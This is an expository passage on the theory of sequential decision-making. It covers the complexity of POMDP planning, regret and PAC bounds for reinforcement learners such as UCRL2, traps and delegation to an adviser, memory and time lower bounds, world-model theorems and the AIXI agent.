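For a long game, the best plan is to listen until one side is two growls ahead. This takes 2.7 listens per door on average, and the agent nets about 4 points per door, or 1.1 per step. As with the van on the mountain pass, the optimal plan sometimes ends very badly, because the agent meets the tiger at about 3% of doors. Waiting for a lead of three would reduce this to 0.5%, but the extra listening would lower the average to just under 1 point per step.

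An agent that acts only on its latest observation can't make use of the second growl, because it has to respond to a growl from the left in the same way whether it is the first or the second. It either opens the right-hand door after the first growl, when opening is worth −6.5, or keeps listening however many growls it hears from the left. Treating the two sides differently doesn't help. An agent that waits for a growl from the right and then opens the left-hand door will always open that door eventually, and half the time the tiger is behind it. The best policy without memory is to listen forever and lose a point per step.

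### Counting the plans

For an agent with memory, a plan for a fixed number of steps is a *policy tree*, which gives a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. A five-step plan for the tiger game specifies 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 actions, each chosen from three, so there are 3³¹ possible plans, or about 618 trillion. For ten steps, the number of plans has 489 digits.

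A planner can discard most plans. The value of a plan is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so each plan for the tiger game is a straight line on a graph of value against belief. The planner needs to keep only the plans whose line is highest at some belief. Of the 27 two-step plans, five survive, and all five begin by listening, because an agent that opened a door first would know nothing about the tiger's new position on its last step. The planner then builds three-step plans out of the surviving two-step plans, and continues in the same way for longer plans. Even with efficient pruning, the exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues introduced became impractical in experiments at about 15 states and 15 observations. Approximate methods did better, and one of them found a very good policy for a robot in a hallway with 89 states, but with no proof of how close it was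 to optimal.

### Logic puzzles in the form of planning problems

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. A program can stay within that limit by working through the tree of possible histories one branch at a time and reusing the same memory for each, but this takes exponential time.

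The proofs of hardness turn logic puzzles into planning problems. The simplest case, which Lusena and colleagues describe, is an agent without memory. The puzzle is a standard NP-complete problem: given a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The planning problem goes through the clauses one variable at a time, and the agent's action sets each variable to true or false. The agent sees the variable's name but not which clause it is in. Without memory, it has to give x₁ the same value every time, so its policy is an assignment. It gets a reward only if every clause is true. Any method that finds the best memoryless policy therefore also solves the puzzle.

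An agent with memory could give x₁ different values in different clauses, so the proof must detect this. The puzzle becomes a game in which the agent and chance take turns setting variables, and the agent must later repeat the values when the process goes through the clauses. At the start, the process selects one variable to check without revealing it to the agent, so any inconsistency might end the game and lose the agent all later rewards. Repeating the game enough times ensures that cheating doesn't increase the agent's expected reward. Deciding whether the agent can win such a game with high probability is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

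The problem remains hard even if a worse policy is acceptable. In the memoryless case, suppose the reward is 20 for satisfying every clause and 1 otherwise. A method that guarantees a tenth of the best value would return a policy worth at least 2 whenever the puzzle has a solution. Every policy is worth either 1 or 20, so that policy would be worth 20 and solve the puzzle. Lusena and colleagues used this argument to show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best memoryless value unless P = NP. Even finding a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one is NP-hard. For policies with memory, even estimating the best value to within a fixed fraction is infeasible unless P = PSPACE. Guaranteeing a fixed margin, such as 5 points, is no easier, because multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes 5 points negligible.

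These theorems concern the worst case, and Lusena and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms may be both fast and close to optimal on many problems. They advise giving up the search for a general method that guarantees both.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP that runs forever, whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. They used processes in which the agent observes nothing, so its policy is a fixed sequence of actions. Such a sequence can encode a record of a computation. The process can't store the whole record, but it can use random tests to check that each step follows from the one before. As Lusena and colleagues explain, the rewards can be set so that the best average reward is close to 1 if the computation halts and close to 0 if it doesn't. Even a rough estimate of that reward would therefore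 be enough to solve the halting problem.

### What discounting makes possible

Discounting makes a near-optimal plan computable again. If no reward is larger than 100 in either direction and γ = 0.95, the rewards after step H are worth at most 2,000 × 0.95ᴴ in total, which is less than 0.5 after 162 steps. A plan that is best for the first 162 steps therefore scores at most 1 point below the optimum, because a better plan could gain at most 0.5 afterwards and this one could lose at most 0.5. There are finitely many 162-step plans, so a program can in principle compare them all, but with two possible observations at each step, each plan specifies about 6 × 10⁴⁸ actions.

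Whether the best value exceeds a given threshold remains undecidable even with discounting. A program can approximate the best value to any desired accuracy, but if that value exactly equals the threshold, no approximation with a nonzero margin of error can rule out that it is slightly higher. An ε-optimal plan is enough for most practical purposes, and the difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find one.

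Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng reduced the computation this takes for processes with a huge number of states. Their *sparse sampling* algorithm needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state. Before each move, the agent simulates every action several times, does the same from each resulting state, and continues to a fixed depth. It then averages the results, working back from the deepest states, and takes the action with the best estimate. With enough samples and depth, its policy is ε-optimal. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

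The amount of computation grows exponentially with depth, however. With two actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 3.2 million simulated steps, and looking ten ahead takes about ten trillion. The sample sizes in the theorem are much larger than ten. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that any method that can access the process only through a simulator needs, in the worst case, a number of calls exponential in the depth. Their method also works for POMDPs if the program treats each belief as a state, because the agent always knows its own belief, but the program still has to update the belief after every simulated observation.

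Another way to make planning easier is to assume that observations are informative. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi require that if two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the observation probabilities they lead to differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. When the agent listens for the tiger, raising the belief in "left" from 50% to 60% raises the chance of hearing a growl from the left from 50% to 57%, so the fraction is 0.7. If listening were only 65% reliable, the fraction would be 0.3.

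Under this condition, old observations soon stop mattering. Two agents that start with different beliefs but see the same things will come to hold nearly the same belief. The planner can therefore consider only policies that use a short window of recent actions and observations, whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, n. The running time is *quasi-polynomial*, growing roughly like n to the power log n. For n = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The theorem thus avoids exponential growth, but large problems remain impractical. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi also gave evidence that no method can do much better under the same condition.

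### Agents with a few memory states

A designer can also restrict the agent instead of the environment. The best plan for the tiger game fits in a *finite-state controller*, a diagram in which each node gives an action and each observation leads to another node, so the agent doesn't need to calculate beliefs. Five nodes are enough, three for listening and two for opening a door. The agent keeps listening while it has heard the tiger equally often on both sides or just once more on one side. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if listening is only 65% reliable, the agent should wait until it has heard the tiger five more times on one side than the other, which takes eleven nodes. There is no known general limit on how many nodes an optimal controller needs, and for some POMDPs no finite number is enough.

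Fixing the number of nodes gives a version of bounded optimality, in which the agent must be the best of those that fit in the available memory. The tiger game has about 2.4 billion five-node controllers, and a computer can find the value of each by solving a small set of equations. The best one is therefore computable, even for a process that never ends. But a controller with m nodes behaves like a memoryless policy for a process with m times as many states, so the puzzle argument still applies, and finding the best controller, or one whose value is within a fixed fraction of the best, is NP-hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (Mundhenk, 2000) covers any policy with a short description. The difficulty of finding the best of these lies between NP and PSPACE, partly because even calculating the expected reward of a single short policy can be hard.

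Economists use the same machines, which they call *finite automata*, to model people with limited memory. Abraham Neyman's 1985 theorem is about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. If they play exactly 100 rounds, players with no limits on their reasoning defect in every round. Defecting is better in the last round whatever has happened before, so there is no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start.

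Now suppose each player has to choose an automaton with at least 2 and at most 99 states. One two-state automaton cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. A player can average more than 3 points per round against it only by defecting in round 100 and no earlier, but counting to 100 takes 100 states. So if both players choose this automaton, neither can gain by switching, and each gets 300 points instead of 100. Neyman proved that nearly full cooperation is still possible when the number of states is much larger, up to any fixed power of the number of rounds, provided the game is long enough and the players can randomise their choice of automaton. Defecting throughout is also still an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation.

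*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes later work that applied the idea to a single agent. In a model by the economist Andrea Wilson, an agent receives signals about whether the world is good or bad and has to make one decision at an unknown time, usually after many signals. Wilson worked out the best automaton with N states, which moves up or down a line of states, ignores all but the strongest signal for each side, and rarely leaves the state at either end. This optimal use of a small memory can look like prejudice. Two such automata can receive the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because one of them started nearer an end and got stuck there after a few misleading signals. An agent with unlimited memory would give the same answer whatever order the evidence came in.

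In Wilson's model the world never changes. Halpern and colleagues considered a world that occasionally switches between good and bad. A risky action gains points when the world is good, loses points when it is bad, and produces a signal. A safe action scores zero and produces no signal. Their automaton has one state for playing safe, which it sometimes leaves to try the risky action, and a line of states for playing risky. It moves up the line after a good signal and down after a bad one. In a simulation where the risky action gained or lost 1 point and the world switched about once every thousand rounds, an automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4 points per round. An agent that always knew whether the world was good or bad would average 0.5.

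Halpern and colleagues could not identify the best automaton of a given size for this problem, but they proved that their design approaches the all-knowing agent's score as the number of states grows, provided that the world also switches more and more rarely. The condition matters because an automaton at the top of a long line of states needs many bad signals before it returns to the safe action, and it loses points in the meantime. If the world switches at a fixed rate, the theorem doesn't guarantee that more memory will bring the agent close to the optimum.

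## A learner whose losses while learning are bounded

The planners in the previous section were given the probability of each action's effects. An agent without these probabilities has to learn about them by acting, and it loses reward whenever it tries an action worse than the best one available. For some learning algorithms, there is a proven limit on the total reward lost this way.

### Optimism and the cost of getting back

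Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on the losses of an algorithm called UCRL2 while it learns. The learner faces a Markov decision process (MDP) and always sees the current state. It knows which states and actions exist, but not the transition probabilities or the average rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the process never ends. The benchmark is the policy with the highest average reward per step.

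UCRL2 relies on *optimism under uncertainty*, which means acting as if the world were the most rewarding one that the evidence still allows. Suppose a familiar action pays 0.6 on average and an untried one might pay anything up to 1. An optimistic learner tries the new action. If it pays well, the learner has found something better, and if it pays badly, the evidence soon rules out the hopeful estimate. The algorithm repeats four steps:

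1. Count how often the learner has taken each action in each state, and estimate the average reward and the probability of each next state.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, shrinking like 1/√N after N tries. Every MDP within all the margins counts as plausible.
3. Find the plausible MDP and the policy that together give the highest average reward. Value iteration does this with one addition: in every round, it shifts as much probability as the margins allow towards the most valuable next state.
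4. Follow that policy until the learner has taken some action in some state as often since the last plan as in all the time before it. Then start again.

How much reward a learner loses from a mistake depends on how long it takes to recover. Jaksch and colleagues measure recovery time by the *diameter* D. For each pair of states, take the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one to the other. The diameter is the largest of these numbers. In a ring of 20 rooms where a robot can always move one room left or right, the diameter is 10. If some state can't be reached from another, the diameter is infinite.

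For S states and A actions, Jaksch and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T above 1,

regret after T steps ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ))

The proof mostly concerns the case in which the true MDP is among the plausible ones, as it nearly always is. The optimistic forecast is then at least about as high as the best policy's true average, so the regret is at most roughly the amount by which the forecast was too high. That error shrinks like 1/√N, and 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is about 2√N, which gives the √T in the bound. The bound also depends on the diameter D because a learner in the wrong state can reach any better state in D steps on average and gives up at most 1 point per step on the way, so it loses at most D points.

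Suppose the robot in the ring has four actions: moving left, moving right, and using either of two tools. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 13,600 · √(T ln 20T). No learner can lose more than 1 point per step, so the bound guarantees nothing until it drops below T, after about 4.7 billion steps, or about 148 years at one step per second. It guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 points per step only after about 560 billion steps.

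Both the proof and UCRL2's own margins are loose. After the robot has taken every action in every room 1,000 times, the margin for an average reward is still ±0.26, and the margin for the next state is so wide that every distribution is plausible. So the algorithm still plans as if any action could take the robot straight to the best room. It needs little computation, though, making at most about 2,300 plans in the first 4.7 billion steps.

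Some regret of this form is unavoidable. For any algorithm, if S and A are at least 10 and the diameter and T are large enough, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). This theorem doesn't apply to the ring, which has too few actions. With 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30, the lower bound is about 1,160 points over the first million steps, far less than the upper bound allows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS).

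*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) later narrowed the gap by replacing DS√(AT) with √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that any one action can lead to. In the ring, where each action leads to a single room, the new bound is about fourteen times smaller. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) claims a bound of √(DSAT), again up to logarithms, which would close the gap.

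The lower bound allows a different hard MDP for each T. In any single MDP, the expected regret of a version of UCRL2 eventually grows only like ln T, at a rate that depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies. If the rules change a known number of times, the learner can restart on a schedule, and its regret grows at most like T^(2/3). But if the rules keep changing at a steady rate, this bound no longer guarantees that the regret per step shrinks. Halpern and colleagues had the same difficulty with their switching world.

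### Counting bad steps instead

An older kind of guarantee is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. It fixes a tolerance ε and limits the number of steps on which the learner is more than ε below the optimum, again with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner can meet this guarantee while its regret keeps growing. If ε is 0.1 and the learner loses 0.09 on every step, it never exceeds the tolerance, but its regret after a million steps is 90,000. A PAC bound also doesn't specify when the larger losses happen, so one could come after a billion steps within the tolerance.

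The algorithms E³ and R-Max, published in 2002, have guarantees of this kind. Their average reward comes within ε of the best after a number of steps that grows like 1/ε³. After T steps, the guaranteed gap is therefore about T^(−1/3) per step, which gives a total regret of about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T.

Jaksch and colleagues also bound the number of bad steps UCRL2 takes. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the learner spends at most 34²D²S²A ln(T/δ)/ε² steps in episodes whose average regret is above ε. An episode is the time between two plans. In the ring with ε = 0.1, the bound allows 694 billion bad steps in the first quadrillion, or 0.07%. This is enough for a user who can tolerate small losses indefinitely, but a user who cares about every lost point needs a regret bound.

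### Two doors, one of them fatal

Suppose a room has two doors and the learner has to open one at every step. The safe door earns 1 point and leads back to the room. The other door locks behind the learner, which never scores again. The safe door is on the right in one environment and on the left in another.

Before its first step, the learner cannot know which environment it is in. If it opens the left door with probability p, it gets stuck with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is at least 1/2. In that environment, its expected regret is at least T/2 over T steps, or 500 over 1,000 steps. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner can find out which environment it is in only by risking getting stuck. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses essentially this example and calls the locked side a *trap*.

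UCRL2's theorem still holds here, but only because the infinite diameter makes its bound infinite. If the safe door gave a reward of only 0.8 per step, UCRL2 would eventually enter the trap by opening the other door to find out whether it gave more. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret over general enough classes of environments end up entering every trap they encounter.

One reply is to assume that the learner can recover from any mistake, as Jaksch and colleagues do by requiring a finite diameter. Another is to divide time into episodes and return the learner to the starting state after each one. A variant skips the reset and compares each episode with the best the learner could have done from the state its earlier episodes left it in. Under this definition, a learner that has wrecked a spacecraft has no further regret, because no policy could do better with the wreck.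 These assumptions are reasonable for a board game or a good simulator, but Kosoy objects that they aren't reasonable for spacecraft or surgery, where a simulator may leave out a detail that matters.

States that the learner may be unable to reach cause a milder problem. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which a familiar action earns 1/2 per step on average, while another leads with a tiny probability ε, possibly zero, to a state that earns an average of 1. If ε is zero, every attempt to reach the better state is wasted. However many attempts fail, the learner can't distinguish zero from a sufficiently small ε. An efficient learner without prior knowledge therefore has to keep trying, so its regret can't grow as slowly as ln T.

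### Asking an adviser

Kosoy's own reply is to let the learner delegate individual decisions to an adviser. At each step, the learner either acts or watches the adviser act in the same environment. The adviser must be *ε-sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the long-run value and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

In the room with two doors, the learner needs to delegate only once. It has two hypotheses, each covering both the environment and the adviser. One is that the left door is fatal and the adviser opens the right, and the other is the reverse. After seeing which door the adviser opens, the learner discards the hypothesis that doesn't match.

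In general, the learner starts with N hypotheses and gives them equal probability. At the start of each interval, it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This is a form of Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser. It updates its beliefs after every step and drops any hypothesis whose probability has become too small.

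The theorem discounts rewards by a factor γ, so the learner looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and it measures regret as a share of the maximum possible reward. If γ is close enough to 1,

regret < C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here t measures how harmful non-fatal mistakes can be, and C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. When the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of requests grows about tenfold, so the adviser handles a smaller share of the steps. A learner that always delegated wouldn't get the same guarantee, because an adviser that chooses at random still counts as sane where no action is fatal, and the learner would keep losing reward by relying on it.

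With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon passes about 320 million steps, even if C is only 1. The theorem also requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. The designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ.

The condition on the adviser seems the hardest to meet in practice. A surgeon who makes a fatal error once in ten thousand operations isn't sane in Kosoy's sense, because the definition allows no chance of a fatal action. Even with a perfect adviser, the result only bounds expected reward, so the learner may still discard the true hypothesis by bad luck and then enter a trap.

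### Enough data, too little time

UCRL2's bound grows with the number of states, which makes it useless for a game like chess. Theorists therefore often describe each state by d numbers, called *features*, and assume that the optimal value of every state and action is a weighted sum of these features. For a chess position, the features might include the number of pieces of each kind. The learner then has to find d weights instead of a value for every position. In 2021 Simon Du and colleagues showed that the amount of data this requires is polynomial in d and doesn't depend on the number of states.

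However, their algorithm could take exponential time to process the data. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) showed in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that this is probably unavoidable. Unless NP = RP, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm reliably finds a policy within 1/4 of the best value, even in processes with only two actions, where the actions have deterministic effects and only the rewards are random. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time program can solve without ever giving a false "yes", and most specialists believe it is smaller than NP.

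The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the process, as in the hardness proofs for planning. Each state assigns true or false to each of the puzzle's variables. The learner sees a clause that the assignment violates and has three actions, each of which flips one of the clause's variables. (A further step reduces the three actions to two.) The solution satisfies every clause, so at least one flip brings the assignment closer to it. The learner gets a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of steps first, its chance of a reward is so small that a polynomial-time learner will almost certainly never get one this way. A learner that finds a good policy has therefore solved the puzzle.

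Random rewards make this problem much harder. If the rewards were certain, an algorithm could solve it in about d × H steps, where H is the maximum length of a run.

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the result by making a stronger assumption, that every randomised algorithm for these logic puzzles takes time exponential in the number of variables. In the earlier construction, a learner that played often enough could begin to learn from the final rewards. The new construction divides the search into rounds and forces the learner to flip at least one variable in each, which keeps the final rewards uninformative for exponentially many plays. With three actions, the time required then grows at least roughly like the exponential of the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller. If the assumption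 holds, this problem has no quasi-polynomial algorithm like the one Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi found for planning.

These are worst cases, constructed to be hard. Kane and colleagues suggest that extra assumptions, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the rest, can make learning feasible. But a proof that a learner needs little data can no longer be taken as evidence that it can run in a practical amount of time.

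### Enough data, too little memory

Too little memory can prevent learning even when the learner has enough time. In *parity learning*, the learner tries to find a secret string x of n bits from samples. Each sample is a random string a and a bit b that is 1 if a and x both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. For x = 101 and a = 110, only the first position has a 1 in both strings, so b = 1.

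Each sample is a linear equation in the bits of x, and slightly more than n samples usually determine x. A learner with memory proportional to n² can store these samples and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. A learner with little more than n bits of memory can test candidate strings one at a time, but this takes exponentially many samples. Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that every algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many samples.

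For n = 1,000, storing the equations takes about 125 kilobytes, while the threshold is 5 kilobytes. Raz notes that a more compact form of elimination needs only about n²/4 bits, or 31 kilobytes. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, states that a learner with less memory than the threshold needs at least 2^(n/25) samples, which is about a trillion here.

Too little memory can greatly increase an agent's regret. Suppose an agent sees each string a, predicts b, and scores 1 point if it is right. With enough memory, it guesses for about the first thousand rounds, loses about 500 points, and then makes almost no mistakes. With memory below the threshold, Raz's theorem implies that it does essentially no better than a coin toss, so it loses about 500,000 points over a million rounds.

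Unlike the results on time, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Lower bounds are easier to prove here because the learner can't look at a sample again unless it has stored it. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a result by Garg, Raz and Tal showing that learners with much less than n^1.5 bits of memory need a number of samples exponential in √n, even when they go through the samples twice.

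In other problems, less memory only increases regret somewhat. In *prediction with expert advice*, a learner follows one of n experts each day and then sees how all of them did. If the learner keeps a score for every expert, its regret compared with the best expert grows like √(T ln n) over T days. Srinivas, Woodruff, Xu and Zhou (2022) proved a lower bound on regret for learners with a smaller memory M, and Peng and Rubinstein (2023) nearly matched it with an algorithm. Ignoring logarithms, the best possible regret is about √(nT/M), so cutting the memory to a hundredth raises the regret about tenfold. This holds if the experts' results don't depend on the learner's choices. If an opponent can respond to those choices, the learner needs memory of roughly √n to keep its regret per day shrinking.

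### A world too large to model

All the guarantees for MDPs above require the true environment to belong to the class that the learner considers. This is close to impossible for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) observe in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the world would have an astronomical number of states, and that the world does far more computation than the agent.

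A bigger computer wouldn't remove the problem, since the agent is part of the world. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a pattern inside a larger computation, such as the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to their neighbours. They prove that such an agent, whatever its capacity, faces a partially observable process with infinitely many states. They also argue that any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But their measure of success rewards an agent for continually producing new behaviour that it can predict, so this second conclusion may not apply to agents with ordinary goals.

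Appel and Kosoy let the learner use deliberately incomplete models. For each action, such a model gives a set of probability distributions over results, instead of the single distribution an ordinary model gives. Any distribution in the set may apply each time, and which one applies may depend on what the learner has done before. For example, a household robot could have precise probabilities for its own movements but only a broad set of distributions for what people will do. This approach is part of a wider theory that Kosoy calls *infra-Bayesianism*, in which beliefs are sets of distributions.

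Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the highest expected reward that the learner could guarantee under the worst choice the model allows, because no learner can match a policy that knows nature's choices. Suppose the van's only model is "snow closes the pass with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3 each day". At worst the pass is worth 70, so the benchmark is the valley road's 80. If the probability is always 0.05, the pass is worth 95, and a van that always takes the valley road has no regret by this standard, even though it averages 15 points less per trip than it would on the pass. If the learner also considers the model "the probability is at most 0.1", which is also true, the benchmark rises to 90. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how precise the true models in the learner's class are.

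The algorithm gets its predictions from something like a betting market. Each model has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true model profits whenever the odds are badly wrong. Its profits are limited by the total wealth, so the odds can't be badly wrong for long. An extra bettor makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards. The learner then picks actions that either earn high rewards or help distinguish the remaining models. The bound on its regret adds the market's errors to the reward lost while similar models are still hard to tell apart.

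For processes in episodes of H steps, with total reward scaled to about 1 per episode, this gives regret of about √(H²S³AT) after T episodes, ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new bound is eventually smaller. With 20 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, it becomes smaller after about five billion episodes, if one ignores constants and logarithms and puts both bounds on the same reward scale. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret here. The theorem doesn't deal with traps, because each episode starts afresh.

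### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough at many multi-step goals, its choices determine an approximate model of its environment, however it was trained. A sufficiently general agent therefore can't avoid modelling the world by learning directly which actions work.

The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the machine, then press the switch, then see the light", or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the *depth*. An agent has *failure rate* δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P whose error is at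 most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's gripper slips with probability 0.1. Before making 100 attempts, the robot has to commit to one of two goals: that the gripper slips at most r times, or that it slips more than r times. An optimal robot chooses the second goal when r is small and switches to the first when r is near 10, so the switching point reveals the probability. A less capable robot may switch a little too early or too late. If the robot's failure rate is 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.045 at a depth of 100 and at most 0.0045 at a depth of 10,000.

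"Contain" therefore means that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't show that the agent has a separate component that stores the model or uses it to plan. Goal depth is essential, because Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about the result of its next action, nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if they are optimal.

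The assumptions exclude most of the difficulties above. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomise, and every state is reachable from every other, so there are no traps. The bound is also weak for rare events. If the gripper breaks with probability 0.001, the allowed error at depth 100 is 0.0047, nearly five times that probability, so an agent can meet the standard without knowing that the gripper can break.

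Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent has one failure rate for all goals. They proved that for every δ below 1, any non-optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the goal fails by more than δ on some deep enough goal. Small shortfalls compound, so if an agent succeeds at each sub-goal 99% as often as the best policy, it succeeds at 230 in a row less than 10% as often. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth, but it makes very deep goals a doubtful route to very accurate models.

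Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is δ, below one half, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For the slipping gripper, with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 100, the new bound is 0.017, compared with 0.045 from the older one. At a depth of 10,000 the new bound is 0.011, worse than the older bound's 0.0045, because its second term doesn't shrink with depth. The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks that it lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. An inspector can use the procedure to check what an agent has learned about a transition, but has to measure that transition's probability first.

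## AIXI, an agent for every computable environment

The learners in the previous section start with a restricted class of environments, such as processes with finitely many states. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) described an agent called AIXI that starts with every environment a computer could simulate, however slowly. No machine can run AIXI, because it would have to examine infinitely many programs, including some that never halt. Hutter meant it to define the best general-purpose agent, which researchers could then try to approximate, and he expected that no other agent could learn significantly faster. The theorems that he and others later proved are much weaker, and one of them turned out to hold for every agent, including one that does nothing.

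### Predicting any computable sequence

AIXI gets its beliefs from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Imagine a computer that runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses. *Solomonoff's prior* gives a string x the probability that the output starts with x:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output starts with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The coin tosses produce a particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability about one in a million, so the prior favours strings with short programs. The computer must be *universal*, meaning it can run programs written for any other computer, given a suitable translator.

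The predictor picks whichever next bit is more probable under ξ, given the bits so far. Suppose some program can compute the whole sequence, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program, known as the sequence's *Kolmogorov complexity*. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sum, so the probability of the observed string never falls below 2^(−K). Each mistake at least halves this probability, because the predictor gave the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can make at most K mistakes. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

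The choice of universal computer has little effect on prediction. Switching to a different one lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of a translator, so a 200-bit translator adds at most 200 to the limit on mistakes. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that for sequences with a random element, the predictions converge to the true probabilities if some program can compute those probabilities.

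### The formula

An environment is now a program q that reads the agent's actions a₁, a₂, … and returns percepts x₁, x₂, …, each consisting of an observation and a reward. Let ξ(a₁x₁ … aₘxₘ) be the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that return x₁ … xₘ when the actions are a₁ … aₘ. At step k, AIXI takes the action

argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(a₁x₁ … aₘxₘ)

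The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ξ(a₁x₁ … aₘxₘ) is the weight of one complete course of events. Its first k − 1 actions and percepts are the agent's actual history, so programs that contradict the history contribute nothing.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last step, m.
- Each Σ adds up the results over all the percepts that could come next, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose the best action given what it has seen by that point.
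- The argmax returns the action with the highest total.

This is the same backward calculation as in value iteration, except that each state is now an entire history.

Suppose an agent has two levers, and only two programs fit its history. In both, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives 0 in the 10-bit program and 1 in the 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 80%. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.2 for the right lever and 0.5 for the left, so AIXI pulls the left. With ten steps left, always pulling the left lever gives a total of 5. Trying the right lever once and then using whichever is better gives an expected total of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever. AIXI's formula leads it to explore without a separate rule, whereas UCRL2 explores by using optimistic estimates.

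AIXI learns from very few observations because its formula ignores running time. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a system whose public key is the product of two secret primes. The public key determines the primes, so AIXI needs almost no further information to read the message, even though no known method could find the primes in a practical amount of time.

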